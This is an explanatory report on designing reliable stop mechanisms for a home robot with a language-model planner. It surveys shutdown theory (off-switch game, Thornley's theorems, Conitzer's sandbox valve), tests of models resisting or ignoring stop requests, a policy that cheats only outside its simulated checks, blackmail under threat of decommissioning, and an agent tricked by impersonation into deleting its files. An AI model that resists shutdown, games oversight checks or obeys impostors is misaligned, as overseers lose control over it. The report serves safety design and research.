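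| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy, a form of policy search | Yes | No |

No method got both right. A robot that ignores stops when it learns may also ignore damage to its own motors, unless the designer classifies the damage as part of the world and the stop as an override. The results also contradict Leike and colleagues' explanation that the difference depends on whether a method learns from the policy it is following. Both versions of Sarsa do that, but only the ordinary version disabled the switch. The difference depends instead on which next action the method uses in its update.

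Langlois and Everitt's most worrying result came from a test in which a robot could earn extra points by exploiting a flaw in its task. Before the robot acted in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in a simulation and blocked it if it cheated there. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced a policy that behaved properly in the simulation and cheated in reality. Q-learning produced policies that cheated in both, and the supervisor caught them. Langlois and Everitt argue that the second outcome is preferable because it exposes the flaw. A home robot's clean record in simulated safety tests is therefore weak evidence of safety if the maker also used those tests to train it.

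A planner that ignores overrides will keep proposing the short route through a person, and the safety filter will have to block it every time. But a planner that adapts to overrides may find ways around the filter. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

### Robots run by pretrained models

Most of this theory concerns software that starts with no knowledge and learns from reward. A language model used as a planner has already done most of its learning. If the maker freezes the model before selling the robot, stops in the home can't change it. They could still affect its behaviour if the robot keeps written notes of past events and includes them in the planner's instructions. A note that the owner always stops the robot near the stairs might lead the planner to avoid the stairs or to wait until she has gone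 out. To prevent this, the maker can keep records of stops in a log that engineers can read but the planner can't.

The theory becomes more relevant if the maker trains the model further with reward, especially on data from robots that people have stopped. Makers often do this with policy-gradient methods, a form of policy search. Leike and colleagues say these methods aren't safely interruptible without modification. The proofs for Q-learning wouldn't apply to a robot trained this way, even if its button worked perfectly.

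Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the off-switch grid without explaining the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a safety score, which doesn't penalize interruptions, of 41.27, close to the best possible. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell, marked "I", for an item to collect. After entering the cell and being shut down, it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

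GPT-4.1-mini scored about −46 with or without the points lost to interruptions. Since trials ended after 50 steps, this suggests that it rarely reached the goal, so its score is weak evidence of whether it would avoid a stop. Çağatan and Zhao also used rewards to train smaller models on four other tests from the set. The training raised the visible reward but didn't improve the hidden safety scores. The tests used text grids, so the results are only indirect evidence about a robot in a kitchen.

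More recent work also uses the term more broadly. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong when it calls for standard ways for authorised overseers to stop software agents. It adds that the system should track any work an agent has passed to others, and have a safe way to resume if the stop proves unnecessary. These requirements are useful for the stop itself, but an agent could meet them all and still learn to avoid being stopped.

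A maker can check for this by training two copies of the robot, one with interruptions and one without, and comparing them in the same few hundred situations. If the interrupted copy more often blocks a doorway, moves the remote or drops a job that people tend to stop, the interruptions have affected what it learned. The maker should also read the planner's reasoning, if it produces any, since a robot may cause a stop only because it misread a sign.

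## Whether a planning agent will let itself be switched off

A robot that learns by trial and error may start to avoid its stop button after people have pressed it a few times. A planner that predicts the results of its actions can work out, before anyone has pressed the button, that a stop would keep it from finishing its task.

### Why an agent with a goal has a reason to stay on

The argument has four premises:

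1. The agent ranks its possible actions by how much of its goal it expects each one to achieve, and takes the best.
2. It usually achieves less of that goal once somebody has switched it off.
3. Its model of the world includes the off switch, and at least one of its actions makes a stop less likely.
4. That action costs it less than it expects to lose from the stop.

If all four hold, the agent will act to stay on. Suppose the home robot gets 10 points for clearing the kitchen, and there is a one in five chance that its owner will stop it before it earns any of them. Its expected score is then 8 points. Giving up 1 point to rule out the stop would raise its expected score to 9.

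A robot that places no value on its own survival may still have a reason to resist being switched off, because it has to be running to complete its task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a line from co-author Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The line answers the argument, made by some people, that a machine won't resist a stop unless somebody programs it to preserve itself.

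Even a goal that specifies no task can lead an agent to avoid being stopped. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an experiment in which software agents driven by curiosity avoided dying in video games. Death only sent them back to the beginning, but the beginning had become too familiar.

The argument doesn't cover every machine. A thermostat has no model of its own switch, and a language model may not pursue any single goal consistently enough to satisfy the first premise. The maker also has some control over the third and fourth premises, since a robot can't interfere with a switch it can't reach. Most theoretical work has instead focused on changing what the agent ranks highest.

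### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start with a robot whose only goal is to do what is worth most to a particular person, but which doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot chooses first. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the home robot is considering clearing out the fridge. It estimates a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −8 because she was saving the food.

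| Robot's choice | She wants it done (60%) | She doesn't (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless owner | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting beats acting by 3.2 points, the average harm her veto prevents (0.4 × 8). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person makes no mistakes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

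The robot gains from waiting because it learns something about what she wants from her decision. It wouldn't learn this from a random stop, such as one caused by a lightning strike. If the robot assumed that she switched it off at random half the time, waiting would average only 1.4 points, so the robot would act without asking.

Real owners make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that she makes the wrong choice, in either direction. Waiting is then worth

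0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 8 = 6 − 9.2*e*.

This falls below 2.8 once *e* exceeds about 0.35, so the robot defers to its owner only if the owner is wrong no more than about 35% of the time.

How many mistakes the robot will tolerate from her depends on how unsure it is about what she wants. If it is 99% confident that she wants the fridge cleared, acting averages 9.82 points and waiting averages 9.9 − 9.98*e*, so it bypasses her if she makes more than about one mistake in 125 decisions. If it is completely certain, it has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake.

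This is a serious weakness, because the robot that most needs stopping may be one that is confidently wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers must represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. They found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more possible actions, as a home robot does.

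They also don't think a robot should always defer. For example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. This is sensible for a toddler, but the same calculation could lead a robot to overrule a tired or confused adult.

Another limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it could find out in some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, get the information and then decide for itself.

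Later work has extended the game without removing these difficulties. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving either side more information can make the robot defer less as well as more. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that a small set of built-in values guarantees corrigibility in a one-round version of that game.

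Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, find that a robot facing a fallible person has to model its own uncertainty if it is to stay under supervision, though this may not be enough. They also trace some apparent human error to the way companies collect data. A person who has to choose between two answers that she can't compare may choose differently the next day, and so seem irrational. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" avoids this. They concede that their guarantees weaken if the robot and the person disagree about the facts, and they leave this problem open.

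### Thornley's theorems and his remedy

The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the more general question of whether an agent that chooses consistently can be useful without trying to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. His three theorems suggest that this is difficult.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the first theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from its last decision, that its ranking of two prospects doesn't change when other options appear, and that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C. If such an agent ranks what it expects with the button unpressed above what it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite ranking, it will reliably cause the press.

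According to Benavoli and colleagues' summary of the second theorem, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these two rankings. This is why compensating a robot for stops seldom works. If the home robot gets 9 points for every stop, it is indifferent to being stopped only when it expects exactly 9 points from finishing its work. A robot that can tell a clean plate from a dirty one will rarely expect exactly 9.

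The third theorem shows that a more patient agent, one that values later results more, may be willing to give up more now to control the button. If being stopped loses the robot 2 points a day, a robot that counts only today's points will give up less than 2 to prevent it, but one that counts the whole year's might give up as many as 730.

Thornley's remedy, "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), drops the assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A robot with these preferences can rank two futures in which it runs for five minutes, or two in which it runs for an hour, but it has no preference between a five-minute future and an hour-long one. Under some further conditions, the robot compares its actions as if none of them could change how long it will run.

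For example, suppose the robot can either start washing up at once or prevent a possible stop first.

| Robot's choice | Plates if it runs 5 minutes | Plates if it runs an hour | Chance of a stop at 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start washing up | 2 | 20 | 50% |
| Prevent the stop first | 1 | 19 | 0% |

An ordinary agent expects 11 plates from starting at once and 19 from preventing the stop first, so it prevents the stop. A POST agent compares 2 plates with 1 and 20 with 19. Starting at once is better in both comparisons, so the agent leaves the button alone.

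The remedy works because the robot loses a plate by preventing the stop. If it lost nothing, or if it prevented the stop as a side effect of useful work, it would have no reason to avoid doing so. The maker can therefore ensure that interference always takes effort, for example by mounting the button where the arm can't easily reach it. A robot that is neutral about how long it runs may also neglect to charge its battery, although a fixed charging routine could solve that.

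It is harder to ensure that a trained model has these preferences at all, because nobody writes them into it directly. Thornley and several colleagues have worked on training learning agents and language models to choose this way.

His theorems also apply only where the agent has some action that affects the button. They don't show that a robot must have one.

### Ranking the stop above every task

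Penalising the robot heavily for disobeying a stop is simpler, but Benavoli and colleagues explain why no fixed penalty is always large enough. They instead give the robot a bonus for obeying the current command, whether that is to stop or to keep running. A bonus for being off, whatever the command, would give the robot a reason to switch itself off.

The bonus for obeying has to exceed the most that the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If one task is worth up to 10 points, a bonus of 11 is enough. But three tasks may be worth 30 points, so 11 is too little, and 101 tasks may be worth 1,010, so even 1,000 is too little. A finite bonus can therefore ensure obedience only if the number of tasks is limited. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 7 is no larger than infinity plus 3, so the robot couldn't tell good work from poor work.

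One proposed way to make a robot obey an order to stop is to score each option with two numbers, the first for obedience and the second for tasks completed. The robot compares the second numbers only if the first are equal, as a dictionary sorts by the second letter only when the first letters match. After an order to stop, stopping with no tasks done scores (1, 0) and finishing a hundred tasks scores (0, 1,000), so the robot stops. While the order is to keep running, the robot chooses an option that scores (1, 7) over one that scores (1, 3), so it still does its tasks as well as it can.

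They recommend building this ranking in rather than having the robot learn it from people's choices. If the training data don't record whether someone had ordered a stop, the robot learns whichever answer was more common and will always favour staying on or always favour shutting down.

Strict rankings work badly under uncertainty, as Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, because any car journey could kill someone. They reply that an order to stop is much clearer, and that the consequences of stopping are manageable if something else can bring the machine to a safe state. When an aircraft's autopilot switches off, for example, a pilot can take over.

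This reply works for an order already given, but it doesn't settle how the robot should treat future orders. If the robot ranks its chance of obeying them above every task, it may spend all day checking its button to raise that chance by a billionth. If it gives this priority only to orders it has already received, the ranking gives it no reason to avoid making new orders less likely. Benavoli and colleagues leave time out of their model, and they leave implementing the ranking in a real system to future work.

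### An agent that aims to be switched off

Conitzer develops an idea other researchers had also discussed, which is to make being switched off the agent's main goal and useful work its second. An agent too weak to reach its own off switch does the work instead, while one powerful enough to be dangerous can reach the switch and uses it. The switch would act like a boiler's safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high.

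In his design, the agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, or closed software environments, with the switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can get out quickly. If the designers worry about unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a website that shuts the agent down the first time it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they can add puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating a real person.

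Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous agent this way, under four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- People test an agent between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That agent immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch.
- People then stop building stronger agents.

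He calls these assumptions strong and presents the proof mainly to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. The fourth assumption is especially doubtful, because a company whose agent has just shut itself down could strengthen the inner sandbox and start the agent again, and its competitors might do the same. Perez similarly objects that no engineer can guarantee how developers will respond.

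An agent with this goal might also shut itself down destructively, or first create other agents to make sure it stays off. People might depend on an agent for years before it reaches the switch. Conitzer is less worried that the agent would waste its time trying to escape, since designers could make it worthwhile to give up after a short attempt. He recommends the scheme only as an addition to other safety methods.

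Making shutdown the agent's goal seems a poor fit for the home robot, whose off switch is a red button on its body. If its arm can reach the button, the robot will press it instead of cooking. If the arm can't, the quickest route to shutdown may be to frighten someone into pressing it, perhaps with a pan of hot oil. Frightening a person in a kitchen takes no advanced ability, so the inner sandbox, which is meant to catch dangerous abilities, may not prevent this. The idea is better suited to software in a closed environment.

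### How often language models ignore a stop

Most home robots in the near future will probably use a language model to plan. Nobody can tell from such a model's code how it ranks outcomes, so researchers have to test how it responds to attempts to stop it.

The highest rates of shutdown resistance come from artificial scenarios. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and that some models interfered with their own shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite explicit instructions to allow it. Most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's instructions. Anthropic's often-quoted rates of 79% to 96% are for blackmail by models threatened with decommissioning, not for refusing to stop.

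In realistic scenarios without such pressure, Chen and colleagues found a 15.8% rate of resisting shutdown, among the lowest for the motives they tested. Perez compares this figure with the higher ones and concludes that the experiments show that models can resist shutdown, not that they commonly do. The tests used different scenarios and measures, so pressure may not explain the whole difference. Models also often suspect they are being tested, and no one has measured how often they resist in everyday use.

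Newer models comply more often when they can check who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop at various points in records of software jobs, with a digital signature the model could verify, and recorded whether the model agreed. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models overall failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of jobs, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on a set of real developers' conversations.

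The researchers also ran smaller tests on the first two sets without the signature. These are the rates for the set with the most non-compliance.

| Model | Request could be verified | Request could not be verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
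| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Some of the non-compliance in the last column may be reasonable caution, since a model that obeys every unsigned request will also obey a stranger's. But doubt about the sender doesn't explain all of it, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' conversations came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. In 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses, depending on the set, the stated reason was that the task came first, although that may not be the real cause.

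The conversations were also the most lifelike tests. Two other models judged how much each set looked like an evaluation. They gave the conversations an average score of 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave records of real use. The other two sets scored about 0.95 and 0.98.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) reports unsafe behaviour in 47.1% of episodes across 12 agents, but this figure covers many kinds of misconduct and doesn't measure how often agents ignored a stop command.

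All of these tests took place in software or simulated settings. A robot's planner also works from camera images and may respond differently. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given to the model as part of its task, not goals it might have picked up in training.

### Leaving the agent's consent out of the stop

If the home robot's red button only sent its planner a request to stop, and the planner failed to comply 3.6% of the time, about one press in 28 would fail. The relay described earlier, tested weekly, fails about once in 12,000 presses.

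Four of the seven models always complied in the developers' conversations, but even a perfect record doesn't rule out rare failures. About 3,000 tests per model could at best rule out failure rates above one press in 1,000, and all the tests came from the same 50 conversations.

The stop therefore must not depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez reaches the same conclusion for software agents, arguing that instructions and training can't reliably enforce a stop, so it has to rely on controls that the agent can't alter, disable or bypass. The home robot's planner should have no access to the relay's settings, the timer or the passwords that let people restart the robot. The safety filter can also keep the arm away from the button and the remote.

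A relay helps only if somebody decides to use it, and the planner could influence that decision. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a stop would score as fully compliant in their tests. If the owner learns about problems only from the planner, she may never see a reason to press the button. The safety filter should therefore have its own warning light, which the planner can't turn off.

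A planner that rarely resists being stopped is still worth choosing, because it is less likely to look for ways around the controls. A maker could adapt the method of Biyani and colleagues by replaying records of its own robot's kitchen work, inserting a stop request at different points and counting how often the planner carries on. But a planner's agreement to stop doesn't show that the robot has stopped, so the robot's "stopped" light should come on when the motors have lost power, regardless of the planner's reply.

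## Who may press the stop and whether they do

Even a stop that doesn't depend on the robot's planner needs someone who is allowed to use it, sees a reason to, and does so. The robot's maker partly determines whether this happens by choosing where to put the button and whether it requires a password.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez breaks the problem into four questions. What can people halt, how quickly can they halt it, and what danger does halting it create? Who has the authority to halt it? What evidence justifies halting it? Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

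Anyone present may press an escalator's stop button, which stops the steps immediately, and the danger is in plain view and takes no training to recognise. Deciding who may stop a chemical plant is harder, because an abrupt shutdown can itself release toxic gas. US law therefore assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators, but the worker who first notices a leak may not be one of them. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

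The home robot needs both arrangements. Anyone in the kitchen should be able to stop the robot there, much as they could stop an escalator. Halting all 10,000 robots of the same model is more like shutting down a plant. Only the maker's engineers can tell whether one robot's odd behaviour comes from a fault in the whole model, so anyone should be able to report a suspected fault, but a named engineer should decide whether to halt every robot.

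One reasonable set of answers for the home robot is as follows.

| Who | What they can halt | Evidence needed | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The robot, its spending and its tasks on the server | Anything that looks wrong | The owner's, helped by a record of orders |
| Child | The same, but only through the red button | Being frightened is enough | The child's |
| Visitor | The same as the child | Visible danger | The visitor's |
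| Maker's remote operator | One robot, or every robot of that model | Fault data or a credible report | The engineers', checked with someone in the room if possible |
| Police officer | The robot in front of them, or others through the maker | Visible danger or an injury | The officer's for stopping, the engineers' for restarting |

A maker is most likely to get the child's row wrong. In one of Perez's scenarios, a software agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. If the stop is in an app, the child can't use it. Perez proposes legally requiring such equipment to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge.

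Nobody should have to be certain of danger before pressing the stop. Suppose an unnecessary stop wastes two minutes and a serious burn takes three months to heal. If we count only lost time, which understates the harm of a burn, pressing the stop is worthwhile when the chance of a burn is above about 1 in 65,000. The threshold for halting every robot should be much higher, because that could leave several people stuck or unsupported.

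If a visitor presses the stop button, the robot should stay stopped until the owner has checked and reset it, even if the owner thinks pressing it was silly. The reset can require a key or code so that a toddler can't restart the robot.

Police officers need a stop button they can find. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco pulled away from an officer who had stopped it. A robot that leaves the house should have the same visible button as an indoor robot, and a phone number that someone answers. After an injury, officers may want to keep the robot off to preserve evidence, so the reset should accept a padlock. Local law determines whether they can insist on keeping it off.

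### The cost of letting anyone stop it

A stop that anyone can use is open to pranks. The British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. On an escalator, a prank stop can injure riders, and often no one can find out who pressed the button.

Washington's transit authority tried to prevent this by not publicising its escalator buttons. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. London instead makes the controls available and fines people who use them without reasonable cause.

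Fines won't deter a three-year-old who likes pressing the stop button, but the maker can make unnecessary stops harmless and brief with gentle braking, a safe state and a quick reset. If the child presses the button three times a day and each stop lasts two minutes, the household loses about 36 hours of use a year. That is tolerable, though some owners will be tempted to tape over the button. A raised collar around it would prevent accidental presses without slowing deliberate ones much.

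### The agent that obeyed a stranger

Remote stops are easier to abuse because the person giving the order doesn't have to be present. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested this on a software agent that took instructions through Discord, a messaging service. A researcher who didn't own the agent changed their display name to "Chris", the owner's name.

The agent refused to comply in the channel they had already been using. Discord gives each user a permanent ID that stays the same when the display name changes, and the agent noticed that the ID and the name didn't match. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation. There it accepted the name and the tone of the messages as proof of ownership. According to Perez, it shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

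Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions, which would partly solve the problem. But the agent would still check the ID itself. Perez argues that the checks on who sent a command, whether they have the authority and how the stop happens should all be independent of the agent.

For the home robot, how much proof of identity a command needs should depend mainly on where the person is and what the command does. Someone standing beside the robot who only wants it to stop shouldn't need to prove who they are. A command from outside the home should carry a digital signature, and so should any command that restarts the robot, deletes its records, gives someone else control or raises the spending cap. A component separate from the planner should check these signatures. It could require signatures from two engineers for a command that halts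 every robot of a model, because otherwise a thief with one stolen key could disable 10,000 robots at once.

The robot stops when it no longer receives the "all clear" from the radio button inside the home, so a neighbour with a jammer could stop it without a signature. That would be a nuisance, but the neighbour couldn't make the robot do anything else.

### Twenty minutes at Davis station

People don't always use a stop even when they have the authority and can see the danger. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. He got caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez, drawing on press reports of the surveillance video, writes that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two tugged at him but soon left, and nobody phoned for help for about twenty minutes. Nobody pressed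 the marked stop button until a transit employee did at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

Indifference is too simple an explanation. Perez cites research on security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, and two of the riders at Davis tried to help the man, though they did not try to stop the machine. Some people may not have noticed the button or realised that it was for them to use.

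After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the emergency buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped another rider, and someone used the stop within about two minutes. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and riders may have learned as much from news of the death as from the campaign.

Training and a clear rule aren't always enough either. Pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time. The industry responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore. Similarly, if a home robot's sensors detect contact with a person and the motors are still running, a circuit outside the planner could play a recorded voice saying "Press the red button".

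### Switching off a robot that pleads

A robot can also make people reluctant to stop it. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues measured how long people hesitated before switching off the iCat, a 38 cm robot with an expressive face. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a game of guessing a colour code, with the robot as partner. The robot gave either good or poor suggestions and was either polite or pushy, which made four groups.

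The researchers had told participants that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order to switch it off came over a walkie-talkie, the robot immediately began pleading to stay on. The participant then had to turn a dial, which slowed the robot's speech until it stopped. The researchers recruited 49 people, mostly from a Dutch technical university, and analysed data from 38, excluding the rest because of software and procedural errors.

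All of them switched the robot off. These are the average times from the order until the dial reached "off".

| Robot's suggestions | Pushy robot | Polite robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11.8 s | 17.7 s |
| Good | 15.3 s | 34.5 s |

Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so nearly all of this time was hesitation. But the groups had only 8 or 11 people each, and Bartneck and colleagues warn readers to treat the results with great care. Times for the polite, clever robot varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the average time is about 15 to 54 seconds. Participants also had no reason to hurry, because nobody was in danger. People would presumably act faster if the robot were about to hurt someone, though the riders at Davis show that they might not.

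Every robot in the experiment pleaded, so the results don't show how much difference the pleading made. Horstmann and colleagues examined this in 2018 with a robot that protested emotionally when people were about to turn it off. According to *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), participants tended to see the protesting robot as more human and to leave it on. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues, which found that people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. An owner who is fond of the home robot may therefore be slower to stop it.

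Oberlender and Erel's own experiment used an industrial robot arm with no face. Forty students each sorted screws for about two minutes while the arm moved as if it were watching. Afterwards a researcher asked them to switch it off to "prevent overheating". For half of them, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed, while for the others the arm slowly folded itself up first.

Of the 20 who saw the collapse, 17 described it in negative terms such as "dying", compared with 3 of the 20 who saw the arm fold. Most of the second group said the robot had gone to sleep or returned to its resting position. They also rated it as more likeable, more intelligent and more alive than the first group did.

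The study measured what people thought after a shutdown, not how quickly they acted, and each person switched the arm off only once. An owner who found the collapse upsetting might hesitate next time. But the slow fold might also make people hesitate, because it made the arm seem more intelligent and likeable, and Bartneck and colleagues found that people hesitated longer before switching off a robot with those qualities.

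### Making the button easy to press

Bartneck and colleagues recommend that interactive robots be intelligent and agreeable so that they seem more alive. A maker might want this too, because a pleasant robot sells better, but it could slow down the person who needs to stop the robot. The maker can keep the friendly manner for ordinary use and take several precautions for the stop:

- Pressing the button should disconnect the planner from the speaker, leaving only the fixed light and sound that confirm the stop. In ordinary use, the planner should never ask anyone not to press it.
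- A stop should erase nothing, and the label should say so. "Stops the robot. Nothing is lost. Anyone may press." would remove one reason for Bartneck's participants to hesitate.
- The slow fold should be for switching the robot off at bedtime. The emergency stop should take the safest route to a standstill, even if it looks unpleasant.

The robot needs a second stop button by the kitchen door, because pressing the one on the robot may mean reaching past a pan of hot oil. It should also have a button low on its base, because someone lying on the floor can't reach a high one, as McCluskey's fall suggests. Toddlers can reach a low button too, which is another reason to make unnecessary stops harmless.

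The weekly test of the stop circuit can double as a drill. If a different member of the household presses the button each Monday, everyone will have used it within a month or so, including any child old enough to understand. The robot should be moving and talking during the drill, because that is when people will need the button. Neither Bartneck and colleagues nor Oberlender and Erel tested drills, so a maker should check how much they help. It could time how quickly people stop the robot in a few dozen households that have practised and a few dozen that haven't.

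### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents under rules fixed beforehand. Perez settled their disagreements personally or by set rules. The study then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

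In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In one, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016, causing a scrape and minor bruises, and then went back to its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez didn't count this as a stop because the harm was already done.

The other 241 incidents did involve a stop:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
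|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff in the system itself | 32 |

Of these, a technical cutoff is the closest to the home robot's red button or protective stop, and it was the least common. Institutions made most of the stops, usually by withdrawing or banning a product, which is too slow to save someone from a moving robot.

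Perez then asked what would have made a stop possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but didn't, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was feasible but something was missing. In 506 of those, it was the legal authority to require or carry out a stop. For physical harm, technology was missing more often than authority, in 51 cases compared with 13.

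But only 9 of those 51 cases involved robots. Another 15 involved vehicles, and 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly over self-harm or bad medical advice. The cases more relevant to a robot maker are those where a system acted with little supervision and caused physical harm. Among these, technology was missing in 22 and authority in 2. The numbers are small, but they support building the stop into the machine before arguing about who may use it.

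The classifications are uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. There is no agreement figure for whether technology or authority was missing. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of 5. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout, 82.6% had no stop, so the main result doesn't depend on how Perez settled disagreements.

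The 80% figure still doesn't mean that stops fail four times out of five, because the database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. If people stopped 95 out of 100 dangerous robots in time, and only the other five cases reached the database, it would show no successful stops. Perez notes that the database does include some near misses but doesn't label them, so nobody can correct for this.

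A robot maker can collect better evidence from its own machines. Each robot can record every press, including those that prevented an injury, and the household can add who pressed the button and why. The maker would then learn how often the stop works and whether visitors and children ever use it.

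## What the law requires of the maker

The maker's records of presses and injuries may be used as evidence in court. Few laws name the safeguards described so far, but a maker who leaves one out can be liable for an injury if a court decides the robot should have had that safeguard.

### How a missing safeguard becomes a defect

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the maker owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury. In a product liability claim, the court examines the product rather than the maker's conduct. A robot has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its design, for example because someone at the factory left the stop button unwired. It has a design defect if the design makes every robot of that model unreasonably dangerous, and a missing safeguard is normally a defect of this kind.

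US courts generally judge designs by a risk-utility test, which weighs the danger against the cost of reducing it. Hubbard (2014), in *Sophisticated Robots*, describes the effect. Sellers pay for an injury if a safer design would have cost less than the injuries it prevented, and victims bear the loss if it would have cost more. In symbols, a design that lacks a safeguard is defective if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

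where *B* is the cost of the safeguard per robot, *P* is how much it lowers the chance of an injury over the robot's life, and *L* is the cost of that injury. The injured person usually has to propose a "reasonable alternative design", meaning a safer version that the maker could have sold at an acceptable price.

### A table saw without flesh detection

On 19 April 2005, Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor, was cutting a piece of wood lengthwise on a small Ryobi table saw when his left hand slipped into the blade. His employer had bought the saw for $179.

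In *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, Torruella (2011), writing for a US federal appeals court, upheld a jury's $1.5 million award to Osorio. Osorio had argued that the saw in the case should have had SawStop, a mechanism that senses when the blade touches flesh, stops the blade at once and pulls it down into the saw. Stephen Gass had invented SawStop in 1999 and shown it to Ryobi in 2000.

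Under Massachusetts law, which applied, a jury weighs five factors: how grave the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design is mechanically feasible, what that design would cost, and what drawbacks it would have for the product and its users. Much of the trial concerned the last three. Gass testified that SawStop would add less than $150 to the price of a saw, which could still raise the price of this one by more than 80%. Questioned by Ryobi's lawyers, he agreed that the mechanism can trigger when nobody has touched the blade, particularly in wet or pressure-treated wood. The two sides also disputed whether such a light saw could absorb the force of stopping the blade. But the jury also heard that a saw with SawStop would still be portable, and that Ryobi was developing its own flesh detection with competitors.

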